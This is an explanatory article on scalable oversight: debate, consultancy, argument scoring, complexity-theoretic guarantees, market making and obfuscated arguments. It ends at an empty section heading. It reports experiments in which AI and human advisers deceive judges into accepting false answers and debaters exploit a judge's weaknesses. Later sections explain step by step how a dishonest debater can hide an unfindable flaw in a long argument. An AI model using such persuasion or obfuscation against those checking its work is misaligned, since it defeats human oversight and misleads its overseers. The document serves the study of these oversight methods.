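# Checking AI-generated arguments with debate and scoring functions

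## Why long AI arguments are hard to check

Debate and argument scoring are two proposed ways to check an AI system's work when it is too long or too difficult for a person to review in full. In debate, a second AI disputes the first one's argument until they reach a single small point that a person can settle. In argument scoring, a program rates the argument step by step, and researchers then test the program. Both belong to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research on how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

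*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by whether a person can demonstrate or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can judge others that they cannot perform, such as a robot's backflip. They cannot reliably judge the hardest tasks, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to detect. A second system could be trained to point out flaws, but its criticisms may also be flawed.

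In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent carrying out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes dozens of decisions, most of which have more than one defensible answer. It might also compute hundreds of statistics on subgroups and write up the most surprising one, a practice nobody thought to forbid. They think even an expert would find the finished output very hard to judge directly.

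Length makes an argument harder to check. If an argument has 1,000 necessary steps, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right. A reviewer who samples fifty steps of a faulty argument will probably find nothing wrong.

The judge is whoever decides whether to accept an answer, either a person or a weaker AI model standing in for one. The judge's verdicts often also shape how a model is trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train AI assistants, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of output they rated highly. As Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training produces a model that sounds truthful but may not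 be.

### The adviser who argues both sides

Suppose x is the claim that a 50,000-line program never deletes a customer's file, and the judge of this claim has no time to read the program. On Monday, the developers tell an AI adviser to argue for x. On Tuesday, they tell the same adviser to argue for not-x, the claim that some input does make the program delete a file. The adviser tries equally hard both times, and the judge hears each argument without knowledge of the other.

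One of the two claims is true. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts the adviser's claim on the day it is true, and b the probability that the judge accepts it on the day it is false. Over many such pairs, the judge rules correctly in a fraction ½ + (a − b)/2 of the sessions, which is the average of a (accepting a true claim) and 1 − b (rejecting a false one). When the judge accepts a claim, the probability that it is true is a/(a + b).

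| a | b | Judge rules correctly | An accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 65% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 60% | 75% |

With a and b both at 0.9, the adviser can convince the judge of almost any claim. The judge accepts nine claims in ten, and each accepted claim has only an even chance of being true. Whenever a and b are equal, an acceptance carries no information, so raising a doesn't make the judge more accurate if b rises with it. The gap between a and b determines how often the judge is right, but the value of a single acceptance also depends on how readily the judge accepts claims. The suspicious judge in the last row accepts few claims and is right less often than the judge with a at 0.9 and b at 0.6, yet an acceptance from the suspicious judge is stronger evidence that the claim is true.

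The gap, a − b, is also the adviser's entire incentive to be truthful. If the adviser gets one point per acceptance, it earns an average of a points per session when arguing for truths and b when arguing for falsehoods. In training, though, a wrongful acceptance does more harm than a wrongful rejection. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas the second only withholds reward from a good answer.

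Researchers have tested this arrangement, which they call consultancy, by having a single AI or human expert argue unopposed for an assigned answer. Michael and colleagues assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. They called this a worst-case variant of RLHF, since an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend false answers. Their judges answered hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The consultant had read the story and could show the judge short verified quotations from it.

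Dishonest human consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time (b = 0.40). Overall accuracy was 74%, which puts a at roughly 0.88 if honest and dishonest sessions were equally frequent. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right in 74% of honest sessions and 87% of dishonest ones, so a was 0.74 and b was 0.13. The human consultants were more skilful and convinced judges more often than GPT-4 did, especially when they were dishonest, so the gap between a and b was 0.48 for them and 0.61 for GPT-4. Michael and colleagues caution that GPT-4 may have lied badly partly because its makers had trained it to be honest. They also found that 52% of the judges' mistakes with human consultants involved a judge who never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

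The same pattern appeared in 2024 when Khan and colleagues varied the strength of AI consultants. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews that work, reports that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the sole adviser to human judges on scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know, such as mirror life. The judges chose the correct statement 51.25% of the time before the session and 48.75% after it. If the adviser argued each side equally often, the judges sided with it about as often when it was arguing for the wrong statement as when it was arguing for the correct one. This result is not directly comparable with the 2023 figures, because the earlier judges could rely on quotations that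 the consultant could not forge. Those quotations, rather than any skill at spotting liars, may explain why the earlier judges sided with honest consultants more often than with dishonest ones.

Forcing an adviser to defend answers it would not have given may make consultancy look worse than it is in real use. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem with open consultancy, in which the model produces its own answer and then defends it. Their judges were weaker AI models checking solutions to programming tasks and logic puzzles. One-sided defence still raised the judges' agreement "indiscriminately", for wrong answers as well as right ones.

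Measuring a and b separately requires questions with known answers, which the hard cases don't have. The Monday-and-Tuesday test can reveal errors without known answers. Suppose the judge accepts 90 of 100 claims on Monday, then accepts the negations of 90 of the same 100 on Tuesday. The judge has accepted both sides for at least 80 of the claims, and so made an error on each of them, even if nobody can tell on which day. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because a judge who accepts exactly one side of every pair might be accepting the wrong one.

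### Contests and absolute scores

In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs argue against each other before a judge, and one wins exactly when the other loses. A debate protocol specifies what each debater may assert, who picks the point in dispute, and how the judge decides. The hope is that if one debater lies, its opponent will steer the argument to the point where the lie shows, so that the judge has to assess only that point. This depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Debaters may also exploit the judge's own weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) calls this the default outcome of training with debate, given current models and protocols, unless designers restrict the debaters.

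Argument scoring replaces the debate with a scoring function, a procedure that gives an argument or other output a number meant to show how far people can trust it. *alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the fullest sketch of the idea and is about hypothetical future systems with superhuman abilities. An AI would write its argument as a network of small linked steps, and the function would combine predictions of how human reviewers would rate each step on its own. Other AIs would then try to expose flaws in the function by producing high-scoring arguments for contradictory conclusions.

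A judge can reach a different verdict by comparing two arguments than by grading each alone. Suppose a lenient judge gives the argument for x a grade of 85 out of 100 and the argument for not-x an 80, with a pass mark of 70. Both arguments pass when graded alone, so the judge has endorsed a contradiction, but x wins if the judge compares them. If x is true, the comparison gives the right answer even though the judge's grades are too high. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a baseline that averages two separate consultancies, one for each answer, to correct for a judge whose scores are systematically too high or too low.

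The comparison also discards the judge's absolute scores. It produces the same verdict for a win by 85 to 80, a win by 85 to 20, and a win by 30 to 25 between two worthless arguments. Because it must pick a winner, it can't show that the judge found both sides convincing, which is a warning sign that absolute scores preserve.

Some arrangements fall in between. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the second AI may agree with the first one's answer, and both can win or lose. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his group's debate experiments, Bowman (2023) wanted judges to stay at 50–50 unless one side gave fully satisfactory reasons, even if that side had clearly argued better. He kept both the demanding judge and the opponent because he did not want to rely entirely on human reasoning being infallible.

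### What a good method has to do

Proofs about debate need a precise stand-in for the human judge, so theorists use a judgment oracle, a black box that answers small questions. Li and colleagues define it as a function that takes a question and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no. An algorithm can query the oracle but cannot see how it reaches its answers. Each query represents asking a person one question, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the aim as solving a broad class of problems with few queries. Unlike a fixed function, a tired or flattered person may answer the same question differently at different times. A proof in this setting also takes the oracle's answers as given, so its guarantees are only as reliable as those answers. Bowman raised the possibility that people have blind spots that no amount of training removes, and said the evidence on how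 much to worry about them was poor.

Two criteria concern who wins. A protocol has completeness if an honest debater defending a true claim wins whatever the opponent does. For example, if the program never deletes a file, its defender wins even against an opponent who invents a hundred bugs. A protocol has soundness if a false claim loses with high probability when the opponent plays well. If the program does delete files, a competent opponent beats the defender in, say, 99 debates out of 100. In the adviser's terms, completeness pushes a towards 1 and soundness pushes b towards 0. Soundness is not guaranteed if the opponent is lazy or colluding.

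Reaching a verdict also takes human attention, which theorists measure in queries to the oracle or in bits read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for a computation of about a million elementary steps, a judge needs to read only 23 bits if the debaters play well. Real sessions take more attention. Michael and colleagues scored their judges on the probability they gave to the right answer and deducted a little for every extra round. The average judge in a consultancy would have scored higher by giving even odds at the start and ending the session there.

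Debaters need computation to play honestly. If the program's honest defender can win only after a search lasting centuries, the debate is impractical even if the judge's share of the work takes one minute. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how both the debaters' running time and the number of questions to the oracle grow in one protocol. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the input (like its square or cube, for example, rather than doubling with every added bit), while the number of questions grows less than proportionally to that size.

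The last two criteria come from argument scoring. Wiggle room is the extent to which contradictory conclusions can both get a high score from the same scoring function. For example, a function has a lot of wiggle room if it gives 90 both to an argument that the program never deletes a file and to an argument that it sometimes does. Reach is the range of true conclusions that someone can support with a high-scoring argument. If a function accepts only formal mathematical proofs, its reach includes theorems but very little of medicine.

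Reducing wiggle room tends to reduce reach, and a function that gives everything a low score has neither. According to the LessWrong post, some reach may have to be given up, for instance by allowing only terms with little ambiguity. Bowman similarly accepted that many debates would end without a verdict, as long as the verdicts reached were right. He hoped to one day answer questions such as which molecules to try against a new disease, and he thought a low-confidence answer to such a question would not help.

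## How debate reduces a dispute to one step

In the game that Irving and colleagues described in 2018, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, see the same question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The agents may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either one to lie. In experiments, though, researchers usually make one agent defend a wrong answer, to see whether lying helps it win. The agents learn by playing against copies of themselves, as programs for chess and Go do. After training, a user can take an agent's opening answer and skip the debate.

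Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. They go on until one agent sees that it can't add anything that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Neither lists every beach, temperature and fare. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because she has in effect admitted that Bali beats Alaska.

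The full case for a destination is a tree of points, replies, and further replies, and a debate follows a single path through it. If both agents are strong, each steers towards the path that suits it best, so the result on that path is evidence about all the others. Similarly, a beginner who watches two Go professionals play one game can count the score and guess who is better, even if they can't judge any of the moves.

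### Cornering a false count

The path is easiest to follow when a claim splits into subclaims, smaller claims offered to support it. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are 18. The judge can add, and can test whether one number is prime, but won't test all 64. Alice must say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 19, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob picks a wrong one, and Alice has to split that range the same way.

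| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 51 is prime, 52 is not | 51 |

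Alice ends up defending the claim that 51 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 × 17, and she loses. She could have moved the error to a different range at any stage, but she could not have removed it. If she had claimed the correct total, 18, and split it truthfully, every range Bob chose would have led to a correct count. The judge's work also grows slowly with the size of the range, since a million numbers need only 20 splits.

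The same decomposition settles disputes about a long computer run. Alice gives the state of the machine at the halfway point and at the end, Bob disputes one half, and they split that half the same way until they disagree about a single step. This method fails if the run involves chance, because Alice could choose the random outcomes herself. She could make each step plausible but the whole run extremely improbable, like a coin landing heads fifty times in a row. Irving and colleagues left that case unresolved.

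Bob wins by exposing one flaw, even if Alice made other good points. In a school debating contest, he would lose credit for every point he left unanswered. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find the one-flaw rule unintuitive and stay attached to whichever point moved them most. An argument that adds up many weak pieces of evidence needs a further rule, since each piece is easy to attack alone. Alice has to state her confidence in each piece, and Bob can attack a piece only if she has overstated her confidence in it.

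### What a judge with little time can decide

To find the method's theoretical limits, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program and asked which questions it could settle with different kinds of help. The example of the program that may or may not delete a customer's file illustrates the differences, provided that program's runs are all short.

The judge can run the program on one particular input to see whether it deletes a file. Questions that a polynomial-time judge can answer without help make up the class P. It is harder to find out whether *any* input makes the program delete a file, because there are too many inputs to try. But an adviser can name such an input, and the judge can run the program on it. Questions whose "yes" answers come with a proof the judge can check make up the class NP. An adviser who claims that no input makes the program delete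 a file has no comparable proof to offer.

A second debater fills that gap, because an opponent with unlimited computing power will name a fatal input if one exists. If the opponent names none, there is none. More rounds let debate answer questions with more layers, such as whether Alice has a move that leaves her a good answer to every reply Bob could make. When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

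| Help available to the judge | Class | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| None | P | Work out the answer |
| One adviser's argument | NP | Check a proof |
| Two unbounded debaters, many rounds | PSPACE | Decide who won |

The proof is short because it relies on an older result, that any question in PSPACE can be written in the form "is there a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, after which the judge says yes?" This is the same as asking whether Alice can force a win. Theorists believe that NP is larger than P and that PSPACE is larger than NP, though nobody has proved either.

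Irving and colleagues describe these results as analogies only. The theorem assumes perfect play and lets the designer choose a judge that suits the problem and never errs on the final step. When the judge is a person, debate depends on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. This might hold because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. But people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a few sentences may not be enough for Bob to persuade a judge to reject a false claim.

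The last step may also involve concepts the judge doesn't know. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice claims that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debate might come down to whether a statement about "left adjoints" follows from three others that both agents accept. A judge with basic mathematics could perhaps check the inference without knowing what a left adjoint is. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy, so they proposed a partial check, which is to ask for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still swinging between the two sides at the end, the debate isn't working.

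### A game with pixels

The 2018 paper included one small experiment, now mainly of historical interest. The judge was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, after seeing only a few bright pixels of each. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% of the time when shown four.

Two debaters, both search programs, saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal to the judge, and could not forge them. An image counted as a success only if the honest debater could beat all nine possible lies about it. With debate, accuracy rose to 88.9% for six pixels and 85.2% for four.

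Those figures depended on making the liar name its digit before play. When the liar didn't have to commit and won if the judge chose any wrong digit, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that allowed debaters to reveal only bright pixels. Under that rule, an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark pixel where a stroke should be.

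### When revealing facts is not enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, generalized the pixel game into a model called feature debate. A world consists of many features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. In each round, both debaters reveal one feature. They never lie about it, since the judge could check and punish them. The judge updates correctly on every revealed feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal, so they can deceive the judge only through that choice.

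If the answer depends on no more features than there are rounds, the judge reaches the true answer, because the honest debater can reveal all the relevant features without help. If there is even one more relevant feature than there are rounds, the judge's error is as large as possible in the worst case. Kovařík and Carey build three kinds of question to show how this happens.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a machine is safe only if all 20 of its safeguards work, the judge gives each an even chance of working, and the debate lasts ten rounds. All 20 do work. The honest debater shows that ten of them work, while the liar talks about something irrelevant. The judge then gives the machine a 1 in 1,024 chance of being safe.

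Other debates are unstable. If the question is whether an odd number of 20 switches are on, a judge who has seen 19 of them still doesn't know the answer, because the last one can flip it. If the judge expects most switches to be off, each new one that is on reverses a confident opinion. On a third kind of question, the liar can stall by revealing an unlikely fault, which forces the honest debater to use a turn revealing an equally unlikely repair. With enough such faults, the debate runs out of rounds before it returns to the original question.

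The first two examples are no longer hard once debaters can make claims about many features at once. Alice can say that all 20 safeguards work, and Bob then has to name one that doesn't. She can also say whether each half of the row has an odd or even number of switches on, and Bob can narrow a false statement down to one switch in five splits. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims, and the commitments they create, are critical to whether debate works. The pixel results fit this view, since the honest side did much better when the liar had to commit to a digit.

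In the model, running the debate in both speaking orders and comparing the judge's final beliefs can also reveal an error without an answer key. If optimal play leads to 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other, at least one is off by 0.2 or more, whatever the truth is. But agreement between the two orders is little evidence that the judge is right. In the safeguards example, the judge ends at 1 in 1,024 whoever speaks first.

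The order of arguments makes no difference when each is independent evidence, as the pros and cons of buying a car roughly are. The length of the debate still matters. Suppose a judge starts at even odds on a true claim, and each side makes one argument per round. The side defending the claim has a hundred weak arguments that each multiply the odds in its favour by 1.2, while the opposing side has three strong arguments that each divide those odds by 8. After three rounds the judge gives the true claim about a 0.3% chance. It takes 35 rounds for the judge to find the claim more likely true than false.

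### Stopping a debater from changing its meaning

High-level claims are expressed in language, which gives dishonest debaters a new way to cheat. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI held debates between people on tricky physics problems, with the goal that judges would find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* that dishonest debaters in free-form debates kept dodging questions and drawing attention away from their weak points. The team then made debaters split their arguments into subclaims and pursue one of them, but the dishonest debaters used ambiguity to avoid being caught.

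One of their examples uses primes again. There are four primes up to 10, but a dishonest Alice claims there are five, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob objects that 7 is the only prime between 5 and 10, she can say that she meant to include 5. If he objects that she has then counted 5 twice, she can say that "between" excludes it. Her second count and her addition are each correct under some reading of "between", but no reading makes both correct.

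Bob can deal with one ambiguous word by asking what it means. The physics debates had too many ambiguous words for this to work, and each argument was limited to 250 characters. A debater discussing a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside could use "the iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and the air, depending on which helped defend the step being challenged. Barnes and colleagues found that pointing out the switch to a judge did not work reliably.

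Their remedy was cross-examination, in which Bob questions a copy of Alice as she was when she made the claim, before she knew which part of it he would attack. The copy cannot communicate with the Alice who is still debating. Bob attacks the count of two if the copy answers that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, and the addition if it answers that 5 is included. If Alice later contradicts the copy, he shows the judge the contradiction. Bob can question copies several times and show the judge only the answer he needs, so the questioning takes little of the judge's attention.

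The copies also let debaters argue about things too large to describe. In the halving game for a computer run, Alice has to state what is in the machine's memory at the midpoint. If the memory is larger than the transcript, she can only describe it vaguely, which lets her reinterpret the description later. With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy about any single bit. Consistent answers commit Alice to a complete record of the run, even though nobody writes it out. According to Barnes and colleagues, this extends what debate can decide in theory from PSPACE to NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" answer may be exponentially long.

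There is little evidence that cross-examination works in practice. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples but reported no trial of it. Because human debaters cannot copy themselves, the team proposed using pairs in which one partner leaves the room and later answers in the other's place, but had not tested this. They also suspected that the game has no stable solution. A lying debater does best if its answers match those of its own copies and surprise its opponent, but the opponent is a copy too. Cross-examination also assumes that Bob knows where to look, which he may not if the argument is obfuscated, meaning that it has a flaw neither debater can find.

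### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues studied a different limit, the judge's attention. They define the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well. Parts of the transcript that the judge doesn't read aren't counted.

The main method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues works for any question that can be computed by a circuit, a network of elementary logical operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or gives the address of one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. In a circuit with s gates, an address takes log₂ s bits. The judge reads the address, the gate's two input bits and the output bit Alice claimed for it, so the total is at most log₂ s + 3 bits.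 Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination too, although Bob only points to a place in the record and doesn't question any copies.

| Gates in Alice's record | Bits in Bob's address | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 10 | 13 |
| 1 million | 20 | 23 |
| 1 billion | 30 | 33 |
| 1 trillion | 40 | 43 |

If the record is a thousand times longer, the judge has to read only ten more bits. If the answer can depend on any of n input bits, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, because a judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can take account of at most about 2ᵏ different positions. Letting the judge choose positions at random and accepting a wrong verdict up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by no more than three bits.

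The method also applies to the judge's own reasoning. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, Alice can write out every step of the judge's reasoning about the transcript, and Bob can point to a false step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which extends PSPACE slightly by giving the judge some fixed advice for each input size.

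Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that, in practice, an input of a million bits needs around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But 20 is the minimum for an input of that size, and the upper bound depends on how much work it takes to judge the original debate. If that work grows with the square of the input size, the upper bound is about 43 bits, and if it grows with the cube, about 63. These numbers are still small, but they count bits, and a person needs context to make sense of a bit. The result also requires Alice to be able to write out a trillion entries and Bob to be able to find the one false entry among them. They list debaters with limited computing power as an open problem, along with whether debates between real language models need as few queries.

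### Replacing the opponent with a market

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed a variant of debate in which one model, the predictor, estimates the probability that a person will end up answering yes to a question. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument to move the person as far as possible from that estimate. The predictor then revises its estimate and the adversary writes another argument, repeating until the estimates stop changing. Developers then keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

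Suppose the predictor expects a 70% chance that the judge will call the file program safe. The adversary points to a bug, and the judge's belief falls to 20%. On the next turn the adversary shows that no input can ever reach the bug, and the belief rises to 85%. After enough training, the predictor should say 85% at the outset, because it has learned where the exchange ends. Similarly, a market price stops moving when no trader has news left that could shift it. The adversary must care only about its next move, because if it planned ahead, it could earn more by releasing its information in tiny pieces.

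*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) recommends market making for groups of language models as a way of "eliciting honest beliefs". But the price settles at what the judge would believe after hearing the arguments. That belief is true only if good arguments persuade the judge more than bad ones do, and debate has the same weakness.

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that market making reaches only NP, giving the example of adding up a long list of numbers when the judge can add only two at a time. In a debate, Alice can state the sum of half the list, and the judge has reason to trust it if Bob doesn't dispute it. In the market, nobody vouches for the adversary's figure, so the adversary has to go through the whole list. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own estimates for shorter lists. The commenter objected that this support might be circular, with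 "8 − 5 = 2" resting on "2 + 5 = 8" and vice versa. In a debate, the opponent could point out a circle that short.

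## Arguments with flaws that cannot be found

In the prime-counting game, Bob wins because he can always tell which half of the range Alice has miscounted, but real debaters often can't locate the error in an argument. Barnes and Christiano continued the OpenAI team's physics debates and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither can say which step is at fault. This is the problem of obfuscated arguments, and they had no fix for it.

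### The debates of 2020

Barnes and Christiano worked with a small group of colleagues and contractors, who took part in the debates. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little calculation. One asks whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues had earlier dropped a puzzle about slinky springs because, although videos showed what the spring does, nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation for the debaters to use.

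Judges recruited online were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano therefore accepted only people who answered all five questions on a reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, which gave them careful judges who were not physicists. Free-form debates in 2019 had failed even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

The team had already made debaters split their arguments into subclaims and had added cross-examination. Further problems led to further rules.

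| Problem | New rule |
|---|---|
| Alice's claims are each true but mislead when taken together | Bob may dispute whether her claims, as a whole, favour her answer |
| Some claims are neither clearly true nor clearly false | Debaters argue over which of two answers is better |
| Alice keeps returning to the same question to stall | A debater pays part of its score to choose the next point |
| Alice overstates her confidence | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |
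| Bob knows that two claims can't both be true, but not which is false | Each answer takes Alice's earlier answers as given |

The rule about confidence is needed because an honest debater can lose if the judge counts only wins. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. Bob honestly says 98%, and Alice says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98 times in 100. A logarithmic score instead takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two debaters gave the outcome. Alice then gains about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false, so over 100 such claims she loses nearly nine points.

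The last rule in the table lets Bob express doubt about a pair of claims. If he gives each a 50% chance and the judge treats them as independent, the judge will think there is a 25% chance that both are true. Under this rule, Bob can instead give the first claim a 50% chance, and the second a 0% chance of being true if the first is.

None of these rules helps when Bob doesn't know where the flaw is. Barnes ran into this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further. She believed that, without friction, they must squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure the second argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. A judge might well have preferred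 the perpetual motion argument, but would have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other to do so, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

### A number nobody can factor

Cryptography provides a clear example of an obfuscated argument. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that no known method could find in a reasonable time. Yet a laptop can show in under a second that the number isn't prime. If an odd number N is prime, dividing 2 to the power N − 1 by N leaves a remainder of 1. For 15, the remainder is 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5. Practical primality tests refine this idea.

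Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into a lower and an upper range and says that neither contains a factor. Both debaters know that she is wrong about at least one range, and Bob has to choose which to dispute. If he could reliably choose correctly, he could keep doing so in smaller and smaller ranges until he found a factor. Since he can't factor the number, he has to guess.

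Alice picks each dividing point so that, as far as either debater can tell, the smaller factor is equally likely to be on either side. After about a thousand splits, a single number remains. The chance that Bob guesses correctly every time is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. In almost every debate, the judge divides RSA-2048 by the remaining number, finds a remainder, and declares Alice the winner.

Bob can also argue that the number fails a reliable test for primality. He then has to prove that the test is reliable, and Alice can respond as he did to her argument, by saying that the proof must contain a mistake, though she can't tell where. In both cases, the judge sees a long argument that one debater vouches for and the other insists is flawed somewhere, and a single step that turns out to be correct.

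No simple rule about the burden of proof solves the problem of flaws that cannot be found. If Bob must point to the flaw, Alice wins with a false argument, so debate loses soundness. Debate loses completeness if a debater only has to say that a flaw exists, because Alice can then defeat any long and correct argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in practice. Bob could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be far easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number, so Alice's failure to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct. They are more worried about arguments that look like honest ones.

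### How to hide a flaw on purpose

Alice can use a method from formal logic to build such an argument with little knowledge. Suppose she wants to defend a false claim F. She picks any statement A that, as far as the debaters know, has an even chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F. Because F is false, the second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false otherwise. Exactly one of the claims is therefore false, but nobody knows which.

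Alice can then split each claim again. To defend A, she picks another even-odds statement B and claims "if B, then A" and "if the previous claim is true, then A". If A is true, both claims are true. If A is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. A similar split of "if A, then F" gives her four claims, each with a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting she has 1,024 claims, and after twenty she has about a million, but in both cases only one is false.

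Alice looks for a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim must also help her argument and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many times, she is either defending something true or has enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for every physics question they had been studying.

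Barnes and Christiano considered two features that might help a judge recognise obfuscated arguments, but honest arguments can have both. First, Alice's argument doesn't match her own reasons for her beliefs, but an honest expert may also have to replace an intuition with a long explanation that a layperson can follow. Second, obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any one of many steps is wrong, but this was also true of some of the honest physics arguments. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out two of these physics arguments, each already had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument complete.

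In those honest arguments, the two debaters barely disagreed about any individual claim. At most, the honest debater gave a claim a nearly 100% chance of being true and the dishonest one gave it 96%. A debater who is certain that one of 30 claims is false, but has no idea which, would give each about a 97% chance, so an answer of 96% doesn't look dishonest. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

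This evidence consists of worked examples, and nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. An expert might be suspicious of an argument that makes a problem messier than it needs to be. But that suspicion may come from having solved hundreds of similar problems, and it would help only if the expert could explain it to the judge.

### What happens to the guarantee of 2018

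Irving and colleagues proved that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE. Obfuscated arguments don't contradict this theorem. In the factoring debate, optimal play means always choosing the range that contains the factor. A debater with unlimited computing power would do so, but Bob can't work out which range that is. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict who wins when both debaters are real machines with limited computing power.

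Barnes and Christiano knew that real debaters would have limits, but they hoped that a trained model would have compact ways of thinking about enormous problems, and that debate would let it unpack just the relevant part for the judge. They came to think this was too optimistic. If debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, a close relative of NP in which the judge may also make random choices and needs to be right only with high probability. The second debater then adds little to what a single adviser can achieve.

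The same limit applies to cross-examination, which had seemed to extend debate to even larger problems. Asking Alice what she means doesn't help if she has stated every false claim clearly and consistently.

An argument can still be trusted if it is short enough to check completely, or if its conclusion could be wrong only when a large share of its steps are wrong, since random checks would then find a mistake. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions can't be justified in either way. A human expert is often entitled to 90% confidence in an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

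### Writing out the whole argument

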